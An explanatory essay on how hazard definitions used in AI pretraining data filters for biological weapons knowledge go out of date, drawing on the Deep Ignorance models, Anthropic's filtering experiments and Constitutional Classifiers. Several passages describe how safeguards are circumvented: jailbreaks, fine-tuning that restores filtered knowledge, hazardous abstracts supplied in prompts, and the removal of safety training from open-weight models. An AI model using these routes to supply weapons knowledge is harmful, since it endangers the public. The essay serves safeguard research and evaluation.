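# Keeping hazard definitions current as science and AI-enabled design tools change

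## What a hazard definition is and how it goes out of date

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, a long first stage of training on text from the web, books and scientific papers. A small part of that text could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sorts the available safeguards by when a developer intervenes. The developer can block access to a dangerous capability in a finished model, try to remove the capability after pretraining, or keep the model from acquiring it. A pretraining data filter does the last of these by removing dangerous documents before training begins, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous.

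A hazard definition sets out what counts as hazardous. It can be a page of written criteria, a list of names, a set of labelled examples, or a mixture of these. Outside language models, governments keep official lists of dangerous agents, and companies that make DNA to order keep databases of sequences that they must examine before filling an order. Each definition reflects the science of the date it was written, and the science then advances. Filtered models have the further problem that a developer cannot change which documents a model was trained on after training it, so the definition is fixed for that model even if it proves wrong. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, can add knowledge that the filter kept out, but removing knowledge after training is much harder.

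Any such definition relies on the idea of uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a piece of knowledge or a tool, compared with what they could do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains how researchers try to measure it. They compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline, such as internet access alone. Because the real task could breach weapons treaties, they often substitute a harmless one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Since uplift depends on the baseline, the uplift from an unchanged paper can rise or fall over time as readers' other resources change.

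### The parts of a definition, and how each one ages

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic that show how a filter uses a hazard definition. They wrote criteria, which they call a constitution, for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tested a list of names that warrant extra caution, measuring how densely a document mentions them. They trained a classifier, a small language model, on examples labelled harmful or harmless so that it could give every document a harmfulness score. They then chose a threshold, 0.939 in the setting they selected, and dropped the documents that scored above it.

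A filter's hazard definition can have up to five parts: criteria, a keyword list, labelled examples, a classifier and a threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined a keyword list with a classifier and took their target from an existing set of test questions rather than defining the hazard's boundaries themselves.

Written criteria go out of date when the facts behind them change. For example, a criterion might allow descriptions of a laboratory method because only a few specialised laboratories can carry it out. Once a supplier sells the method as a kit, the criterion is wrong, even though it still reads sensibly.

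A keyword list goes out of date as vocabulary changes, because it cannot contain a name that scientists had not yet coined when it was written. O'Brien and colleagues used a multi-stage filter that sent a document to the classifier only if it contained at least two listed terms. This saves compute, but a paper about a new technique under a new name could pass without the classifier ever scoring it. Even a new keyword list is imprecise. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary and concepts, so keyword rules do not separate them.

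Labelled examples are only as current as the sources used to make them. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers with, so they had a language model write some. The harmful ones answered questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that appeared in 2024, and the harmless ones answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark from 2020. This was a reasonable start, but a classifier could miss a hazard from 2025 without scoring any lower on such a test, and its developer would have no warning. Hate speech researchers have met the same problem, so *Hatevolution* (2025) tests language models on yearly shifts in meaning and on newly coined words, then compares the resulting rankings with those from fixed benchmarks.

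The classifier itself also decays, though the measurements come from content moderation, not biology. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) trained comment-moderation classifiers on text from one period and tested them on text from others. Performance fell as the gap widened, and classifiers trained before the pandemic degraded markedly when COVID-19 brought a rush of new words. The loss was much greater on text newer than the training data; classifiers did nearly as well on older text, perhaps because news vocabulary accumulates and old words stay in use. *HALTT* (2026) reports that studies of hate-speech classifiers consistently find sharp drops in performance on text far in time from the training data. The vocabulary of online abuse changes faster than that of virology, so the rate of decay probably does not carry over to biology. The asymmetry might, which would suggest that retraining on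 recent text need not reduce accuracy on old hazards by much.

The threshold in a hazard definition can also go out of date, because it balances safety and usefulness for one particular classifier and body of text. If scientists start to publish heavily on a borderline subject, the same threshold removes a different share of the literature.

The parts of a hazard definition go out of date separately, so a developer can update one without changing the filter. If the developer rewrites the criteria but keeps the old labels, training the filter on those labels will reproduce the old definition.

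### Four kinds of change

A hazard definition can go out of date when a new technique removes a difficulty that used to prevent misuse. Much dangerous information has been fairly safe to publish because few people could act on it. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, recalls the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts at biological weapons failed even though its lead scientist held a doctorate in virology and had relevant written protocols. One likely obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to make little difference to muscle memory, such as the handling of a pipette. But a good assistant might supply undocumented tweaks that an expert could put into words, and knowledge that is spread across several specialities. If it did, the old protocol would become more dangerous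 even though its text had not changed.

How far this has happened is unclear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Troubleshooting a protocol on paper is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices with language models from mid-2025 attempted virology-related laboratory work. The trial found no statistically significant overall uplift, though there were signs of help on individual steps. It had limited power to detect an effect because so many participants in both groups failed to finish, and stronger models have come out since.

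**A published result links known facts.** A benign example comes from medicine. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical literatures were relevant to each other, although their authors did not know it. *EpiphaNet* sets out his reasoning for Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. A few reports described raised blood viscosity and stiffer red blood cells in Raynaud's patients. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's, showed that dietary fish oil lowers viscosity and makes red cells more flexible. Together, these findings made fish oil a candidate treatment. Swanson called such unnoticed connections undiscovered public knowledge, and Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, notes that clinical researchers later validated much of his work.

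In 1988, Swanson found eleven indirect connections between the research literatures on magnesium and migraine. He later counted citations of three earlier reports that had linked the two directly, in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*. Other papers had cited those reports twice before 1988. About 57 articles cited them over the following ten years, and all but two of those also cited Swanson, whose 1988 paper had changed the value of the older reports.

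This is a problem for data filters, because they score documents one at a time. Neither the fish oil papers nor the Raynaud's papers described the treatment. If a connection like this were hazardous, a filter could remove the paper that made it but leave the separate facts in the training data, and a capable model might then connect them again. Removing those facts as well would take out a good deal of ordinary science.

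**Design tools turn ordinary biological data into a capability to design biological agents.** Sandbrink introduced the term "biological design tool" for AI systems that train on biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. In wider use, it covers models that train on protein or genome sequences and predict or propose biological structures or functions. Public databases have held such sequences for decades as reference material, but no one could learn to compose a genome by reading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers recently used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first generative design at the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people, and AI-generated designs often fail and still need laboratory testing. Even so, a hazard definition based only on the danger of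 each individual sequence does not account for what design tools can now do with a collection of them.

New AI-enabled biological tools are being released quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey, which found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

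**Countermeasures or better knowledge can make an old hazard less serious.** Doctors could do little for plague patients until antibiotics made the disease treatable in the 1940s, which reduced the potential harm from information about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists broad-spectrum antivirals, reduced indoor transmission of pathogens and faster detection among possible mitigations, and these could do the same for other agents. A hazard also becomes less serious when a feared method turns out not to work. These reductions are not always permanent. After smallpox was eradicated, countries stopped routine vaccination, immunity faded, and the virus became more dangerous to the population than when the disease was common.

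### Two errors

An out-of-date definition can miss new hazards and can remove useful science for no gain. Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio find both problems in current models, some of which freely provide high-risk information while others refuse benign scientific questions. They attribute this to the lack of a clear definition of what is hazardous. They propose dividing biology into three sets of topics: a narrow set to exclude from training data and refuse to general users, a broader dual-use set for verified scientists, and a benign or nearly benign set that models should always answer. Fifteen experts wrote 542 test prompts across the three sets, with three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues still describe the boundary as a gradient rather than a solid line.

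With a given hazard definition, a developer can trade missed hazards against wrongly excluded papers by moving the filter's threshold. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harms the neighbouring subjects, harmless chemistry and biology. As the definition ages, both errors can get worse at once, because the filter misses new dangers and still excludes legitimate papers over obsolete ones. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the new hazards but discard even more good science, so reducing both errors requires revising the definition.

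The errors also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. A researcher whose request is refused can complain. But if the developer removed papers on some branch of virology from the training data years earlier, the model just gives poor answers on that subject, and the user has no particular reason to blame a filter.

### How long a correction takes

If an institution reviews its definition every R months and relevant discoveries arrive evenly over time, the average delay between a discovery and the next review is R/2 months. The delay ranges from almost nothing for a discovery made the day before a review to almost R months for one made the day after. The additional delay after the review depends on where the definition is set out.

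Updating a deployed safeguard, such as a program that screens questions to a running model, adds only the time it takes to install the change. Changing the training data of a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's own servers, takes longer because the developer must train and release a successor and then retire the old model, which people keep using in the meantime. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published, cannot recall or alter the copies. Hosting sites can take the model down, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep running it and no user has to adopt an update, so the delay has no end date.

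The figures below are illustrative, with R = 24 months, one month to install a change, six months to train and release a successor, and six months to retire the old model.

| Where the definition sits | Average delay | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed safeguard | R/2 + installation | 12 + 1 = 13 months |
| Hosted model | R/2 + training and release + retirement | 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 months |
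| Published open-weight model | No end date | None |

Reviewing every year instead of every two years would cut these averages to 7 and 18 months. For the hosted model, even daily reviews could not bring the delay below 12 months, so the developer would do better to shorten the retraining.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every relevant discovery at the first opportunity, so it understates the wait if they miss any. If each review catches a given discovery with probability p, the average wait becomes R/2 + R(1 − p)/p. With R = 24 months and an even chance of a catch, the average wait is 36 months before any installation or training begins. Discoveries also arrive unevenly. When their pace is rising, more of them fall late in the review cycle, which shortens the average wait slightly, but more of them are also waiting at any one time.

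Institutions can organise reviews in a few ways. A scheduled review takes place at fixed intervals, so R/2 applies directly. It is easy to audit because an outsider can tell when one is overdue. A triggered review starts with an event, such as a new result, dataset or test score, so R/2 is replaced by the time people take to notice the event and act on it. This may take a few weeks, or may never happen if nobody is watching for the right event.

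Horizon scanning is a structured search by experts for developments that could create or remove a hazard in the coming years. It can allow a definition to change before the discovery arrives. For an open-weight model, this is the only kind of foresight that helps, because any review after release comes too late for that model. However, some forecast hazards will never appear, and developers will have removed the science around them unnecessarily.

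## The Deep Ignorance models: a hazard definition that cannot be changed after release

Several AI companies have said that they filter hazardous text out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed these statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much it had removed, or how the filter was tested. Their own Deep Ignorance models are the best-documented example of a frozen definition, which a developer can't change for a given model once training is over.

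O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained a set of language models from scratch and published them in August 2025 with the filtering code. They revised their paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but they could not change the copies of the models that other people had already downloaded.

Later science can make such a definition wrong in two ways. A discovery may make an old document dangerous after the document has passed the filter and the model has trained on it. Or the discovery may appear after training in a new document, which the model has not learned from but a user can still supply with a question.

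### How the team built the definition

The definition starts from two collections of scientific papers released with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. One has 24,453 papers of "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but harmless enough to study openly, and the other has 66,360 papers on general biology. The first collection includes the papers used for the benchmark's biology questions, which cover six topics, including dual-use virology, viral vectors and bioterrorism. WMDP appeared in March 2024, so the expert judgements are at least that old.

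Both kinds of label can become outdated, so the filter may learn to keep papers that a new technique has made dangerous and remove papers that a vaccine has made less worrying. The "harmless" label was also weaker than it sounds, because it partly meant that a paper was outside the benchmark's chosen topics. WMDP used keywords to keep those topics out of the general collection.

O'Brien and colleagues built a keyword list by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from the hazardous papers. The main text gives the number of papers processed as 24,453, the full set, but the appendix gives it as 15,231, the portion used for training. Llama then judged each term on its own for relevance to biological risk. The team kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled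 collections. This left 6,178 terms.

The 40% rule records how scientists used each word at the time. Suppose a laboratory method was common in ordinary biology in 2024 and hazardous work takes it up in 2026. Its name would have failed the rule when the team compiled the list, and it stays off the list however the literature changes. The team also told Llama to skip words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus". In 2019 "coronavirus" was a specialist's word and would have made a good keyword. (The plural got onto the list anyway.)

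The list's breadth helps somewhat to keep it from going out of date. A published sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", so a paper on a new virology method would probably contain two listed terms whatever scientists called the method. The list works less well for a hazard from a field that the labelled papers hardly covered.

In the main stage of training, 91.58% of documents contained fewer than two terms from the keyword list, and the pipeline kept them without further checks. If a developer updates the classifier with better examples but doesn't update the keyword list, the classifier still won't check these documents.

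The keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous papers in a labelled test set, but about 42% of what it flagged was harmless. That share rose to about 56% when the team added ordinary web documents to the test. The 98% measures agreement with the old labels, so a new class of hazard would not lower it.

**The classifier.** The team made the classifier by fine-tuning a small language model called ModernBERT on 198,184 examples. Of these, 67,517 were hazardous:

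| Source of the hazardous examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers labelled by WMDP's experts | 15,231 |
| Machine-written versions of those papers | 45,801 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 6,485 |

The machine-written versions recast each paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. This helps because hazardous knowledge on the web may not look like a journal paper, but the rewrites add no new science. About nine in ten hazardous examples are WMDP papers or rewrites of them, so each expert judgement about a paper now counts roughly four times. A reviewer who wants to reverse a judgement also has to find and relabel the rewrites.

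The classifier's harmless training examples included general biology papers, web documents, and material on chemistry, physics, economics, law and cybersecurity. This made sense for a filter aimed at biology, but if a chemistry result later mattered for biological weapons, the classifier would have been trained to let similar text through.

The team had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged, with instructions to label borderline cases hazardous and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID-19. The model's reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, so it could apply the instructions to a document but could not account for a 2024 result that changed what the document could be used for.

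As precautions, O'Brien and colleagues redacted the hazard criteria in those instructions and withheld the removed documents. That seems sensible, but it makes outside review harder, because a biologist can inspect the method and the sample of keywords but not the criteria, which need updating as the science changes.

The classifier scores a long document in pieces, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any piece scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold. In the final stage of training, this removed about 5% of documents, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5. The low threshold leaves some margin for change because it also removes documents that only slightly resemble known hazards, but it doesn't help with new hazards that don't resemble them.

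Based on these dates, the expert labels were about 17 months old when the models were released and more than two and a half years old by October 2026. This was a research project and the team planned no regular reviews, though a review would make no difference to the models already released.

### What the filter removed

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. Half of the last 50 billion came from web pages and the rest mainly from scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material. The unfiltered model has the same design and was trained on the same number of tokens, so differences in the scores should come from the filter.

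The team tried several combinations. Their "strong" filter removed every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents (about 35 million) in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. Their "weak" filter was identical in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. So for the two models the team featured most, they filtered the bulk of the training data by keywords alone.

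O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a revised version of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer. Three other language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone, so the team dropped those and kept 868. They also made a harder version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

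| Filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong: keywords in both stages | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak: keywords, then keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier in both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

With the answer options hidden, every filtered model scored close to chance. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 9 to 12 points above chance, which may partly reflect test-taking tricks that the repairs did not remove. Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. When the team trained the models further on the removed subject, the filtered models resisted relearning it much better than models with safeguards added after training, though O'Brien and colleagues do not expect this resistance to withstand unlimited good data.

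There are two reasons for caution about these scores. First, the team deliberately kept the unfiltered model weak, training it only until it passed 50% on the original test, where Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores 72%. Second, the hazardous papers used to train the filter include those behind the test questions, so a low score shows that the filter enforces WMDP's definition, not that the definition is still right. The same models would get the same scores in 2030, even if the science had changed by then.

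The team also looked at a few documents the filter had removed. Most were biomedical papers, as intended, but the filter had also removed a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues think the rate of such mistakes is probably high, though they did not measure it on the training data.

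O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that the models did about as well on most tests after losing up to a tenth of their training documents. They concluded that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much. This is good evidence that a broad filter does little damage to general ability, but weaker evidence about how it affects specialists. To measure harmless biology separately, the team used high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap with the hazard test. The biology score would therefore not reflect any loss of useful virology.

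### What a revision costs

Suppose the developers learn that part of the definition is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail to work out what a correction would take. One training run used about 3.14 × 10²² floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Making the examples, training the classifier and running it over both stages took another 2.62 × 10²⁰. The ratio is

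2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%, or about 1/120.

Retraining the model once takes enough computation to rebuild the whole filter every month for ten years. A developer who changed the keywords but kept the old classifier would need even less computation per revision. They would have to rerun the classifier, which took about 29% of the filter's computation, or about 0.25% of the computation used to train the model. They would not have to repeat the step of rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles, which took about half of the filter's computation.

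These ratios slightly understate how much chip time relabelling takes. The filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while a training run took about 15,600, so the ratio in chip-hours is closer to 1/5. The difference probably arises because keyword matching runs on ordinary processors and a small classifier leaves large chips partly idle. A better-organised pipeline could probably close much of the gap.

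The arithmetic also leaves out the cost of experts. WMDP reports spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, while the compute contract for all of the Deep Ignorance pretraining runs came to $476,000. A revision should cost much less than the original work because it would need new expert labels only where the science had changed, but paying biologists would probably still be the main expense in relabelling.

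Updating the filter does not change a model that has already finished training. During training, each document makes small adjustments to billions of parameters, and these mix with the adjustments from millions of other documents, so deleting a paper from the dataset afterwards has no effect on the model. To apply the new definition in full, the developer has to refilter the data and retrain the model from scratch, which together take about 100.83% of the original computation.

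A developer may be able to apply a new definition without repeating all of the training. The final stage used only 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, and the team kept copies of the models from just before it. A developer could start from one of these copies, filter the final stage's data by the new definition and repeat only that stage, using about 9% of the computation needed for full training. This would help if the newly hazardous documents were mostly in the final stage, which is plausible because scientific papers made up almost a quarter of it. It would not remove anything the model had learned from the web earlier. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the effect of filtering only the final stage, as all their filtered models had a filter in both stages.

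Either way, the result is another model, and if the old one was released with open weights, someone who wants the newly hazardous knowledge would keep the old copy. That copy matters less as stronger models replace it, provided developers filter those models by a current definition. Developers can also try to repair a trained model, which is the subject of the next case.

Relabelling is therefore most useful before the next training run. A company that waits until the run is due before starting a review may have to either delay the run or use old labels for another generation of models. It can avoid that choice by keeping the labels up to date between runs, which takes about 1% of the computation used for training.

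### Knowledge that arrives after training

A model that finished training in 2025 cannot have learned from a paper published in 2026, but a user can paste the paper into a prompt, or the model can find it with a search tool. The filter does not prevent either, because it was applied only to the training data.

To measure how much filtering helps in this situation, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's hazardous papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested the models on the questions with and without the abstracts.

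The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues report that providing the abstracts raised the filtered models' scores almost to the level of the unfiltered model. The remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine a text with background knowledge, and the filtered models had less background knowledge.

The abstracts came from papers already in the hazardous collection, but their age should not matter. A filtered model has not learned from the old papers or from any new ones, and it can process both when someone supplies them. If anything, the filter should do worse against new discoveries, because a search tool can find a hazardous paper published next year, which no one could have used to improve the filter.

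The test was easy, though, because it always supplied the abstract that contained the answer. Real misuse would involve finding the right papers, noticing which ones conflict and filling in what they leave out. A model without the background knowledge might fail at those tasks even with a good search tool, so filtering could still give some protection against misuse of new knowledge, but the experiment does not show how much.

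One of the safeguards the team added after training stopped models from using the supplied abstracts. But no combination of safeguards they tried worked when they both trained a model further on the hazardous subject and gave it the source text.

At the time, O'Brien and colleagues thought the practical danger was limited. They argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool offers little uplift, since a person could use the same tool without the model. That was a fair point about the chatbots of mid-2025. By autumn 2026, O'Brien no longer thought the argument was good enough, because AI agents had begun to do long stretches of work and greatly helped even people with the relevant skills.

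O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models become more capable. A lasting safeguard for open-weight models would have to prevent them from learning the hazardous subject later, or from reasoning about it when given text on it. Researchers do not yet know how to build one. If O'Brien is right, keeping the training filter's definition current is still useful but protects against less each year, as models rely less on what they memorised and more on what they can look up and work out.

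The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage when a model runs on its developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use knowledge out of the model, put it in a separate database and connect the database only for trusted users. The rules for the database would then contain part of the hazard definition. The provider could add a document, or withdraw one that had become dangerous, without retraining the model. This does not work for open-weight models, because the people who run them decide what to connect.

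### Whether a broader filter buys time

Developers who cannot correct a definition after release might try to make it broad enough to cover hazards that nobody has identified yet. The strong filter reduced general ability only slightly, which makes this approach more attractive. On known hazards, models trained with the strong filter scored about the same as those trained with the weak one, so the extra breadth added very little protection there. Any benefit would have to come from removing documents that contain future hazards, which WMDP's questions cannot measure.

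*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied a more precise method, which removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of each document. One reason to filter this way is that models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that judges whole documents must either let such fragments through or discard a lot of harmless text to catch them. O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, for instance, keeps a document that contains only one listed term.

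Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version of the method, they let the model process medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. In the other, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

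They measured success by how little computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one on medical text. Both token-level and document-level filtering worked better as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the version with blank markers was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering also reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

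This is a large improvement for knowledge that the definition covers, but it could make matters worse for knowledge outside it. A document filter removes whole papers, including passages that nobody thought hazardous at the time, some of which may later turn out to be dangerous. A token filter keeps those passages. The imprecision of O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter may therefore give some accidental protection against future discoveries.

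A developer could restore some of that margin by setting the token filter's threshold low. Rathi and Radford tried this with models of up to 521 million parameters. The more tokens they removed, the less medicine the models learned, and larger models recovered much of their other knowledge from the remaining text. But the aggressive filters reduced performance in all areas. A low threshold also widens the definition only around what it already covers, because the extra tokens it removes are the ones the classifier scored as most likely to be medical.

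When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though a low threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough. Classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences were only slightly worse at picking out tokens than classifiers trained on a label for each token. This could speed up a revision, because reviewers could mark a new paper as hazardous and leave the classifier to find the relevant passages.

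A filter whose labels contain random errors still removes a good part of the material on every hazardous subject, but one whose labels follow an out-of-date definition may remove nothing on a new subject, in which case the model learns that subject as well as any other.

Rathi and Radford also tested errors that were not random. They trained a larger classifier on the output of a small, weak one. The larger classifier did better than the small one on tokens but worse on whole documents. But the weak classifier, though it judged some medical text badly, had learned from examples of medical text, whereas a definition from 2024 may have no examples of a hazard from 2026. The experiment gives little reason to think a classifier could fill in a subject missing from its examples on its own.

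Researchers could test directly, without using dangerous material, whether broader filters stay effective for longer. They could build a medical filter from papers published before 2015, apply it to training data that runs to 2025, and see how much a model trained on the filtered data learns about treatments discovered in between. Repeating this with broader and narrower filters would show how many years each one stays effective. Neither team set up its main experiments this way, so the advantage of broader filters is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

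The results may also not extend to much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples a filter misses, or from a few examples supplied in use. A new hazard would be a hard case because it may begin with only a handful of papers, far fewer than medicine has, and missing those few might be enough for such a model to learn the ability.

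One clear advantage of a broad hazard definition is that developers can reverse it. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. They conclude that a developer could later train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. If a definition is too broad, the developer can restore what was missing and publish the result, and legitimate users have every reason to switch to it. If the definition is too narrow, the developer cannot fix it this way. For an open-weight release, this is a good reason to remove the doubtful cases.

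## Anthropic's data filter and the safeguards that can be changed after training

A company that runs a model on its own servers has more ways to correct a hazard definition than the publisher of an open-weight model. It can retrain the model, screen what users type and what the model writes, or limit who may use it. Anthropic, which keeps the parameters of its Claude models private, has worked on both data filters and screening. An Anthropic employee has publicly explained why the company prefers screening, and a researcher who builds filters has replied.

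### Anthropic's experiment of August 2025

Chen and colleagues compared their small fine-tuned classifier and their list of names with other ways of spotting text about weapons. One was FastText, a simple classifier based on pairs of words. Another was to prompt a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to flag text that violated the written criteria. The other methods compared the predictions of two language models, one of them trained on a lot of hazardous text. If that model predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document was probably hazardous.

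Sonnet with the written criteria did best on the team's machine-written test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, while the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 combines missed hazards and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. Running Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model instead and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

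The two-step filter did not work. Models trained on its output answered hazardous questions slightly better than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the machine-written ones in the test, and that a prompt may be a poor way to define something as nuanced as harm. Adding the list of names to the small model did not reliably help either, so they used the small model by itself.

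The fastest way to update a filter would be to rewrite the criteria and give them to a large model, without any new labels. That approach performed best in the test but then failed as part of a filter. A developer who revised a definition this way might have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the revision had worked, which would slow the update.

Chen and colleagues trained models from scratch in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. They then tested the models on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. At a size they call medium, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They report this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

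(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Out of a thousand questions, the filtered model would answer about 308 correctly, the unfiltered model 337, and random guessing 250. If the two margins are independent standard errors, the true reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 50% of the score above chance on their multiple-choice questions, by the same formula. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different questions and models.

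Subtracting chance is reasonable, since a model that has lost all its knowledge of a subject should still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. But Anthropic's unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so removing a third of that knowledge is weak evidence of what the same filter would do to a much larger model. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to measure how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or supplying text in a prompt.

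With the filter set at the chosen threshold, the team found no significant drop in any of its tests of harmless abilities, which included chemistry and biology.

### The argument for classifiers, and the reply

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering training data was not the right safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering's main attraction is that a model without dangerous knowledge cannot give it to someone who steals the parameters or jailbreaks the model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safety training. But when Anthropic filtered out only text directly related to weapons, the models' abilities changed fairly little, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that going further would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become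 much less useful to scientists.

He also expected filters to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering this kind of material but did not think it gave enough assurance. Wei preferred the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which he considered adaptable and easy to update.

These classifiers monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. Anthropic trained the original ones on synthetic data, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computation. An updated version was about as robust in synthetic tests, increased refusal rates by 0.38%, and needed a moderate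 amount of extra computation.

Wei praised the classifiers as easy to update in response to new jailbreaks. A new jailbreak is a new way of getting the same hazardous material, so the developer can respond without changing the hazard definition. Being easy to update would also help with a new scientific hazard, but only after someone had noticed the hazard and added it to the criteria.

A co-author of the Deep Ignorance paper replied on a forum where another user had quoted Wei. This was probably Kyle O'Brien, because the reply mentions research plans at Geodesic Research, where O'Brien works. He welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before changing his view of filtering either way. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages, whether it had tested textbook knowledge or practical tasks, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated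 from simpler ones. He also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In the Deep Ignorance project, replacing deleted documents with extra copies of general biology papers had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

He agreed that naive filters would tend to be imprecise, but thought nobody yet knew how precise a good one could be, and cited his own team's results with the Deep Ignorance models. Those results are a fair answer to the claim that filtering must make a model useless to biologists, though the models are far less capable than the ones Wei was discussing.

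He also argued that the answer depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about who might misuse a model and how. If only a small group of scientists needs the dual-use knowledge and the risk comes from the general public, a developer could train one model on filtered data and give it to more than 99% of users. It could then train a copy further on the removed documents and offer that copy to biologists who register. The case for filtering is even stronger for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safety training and run it without a classifier.

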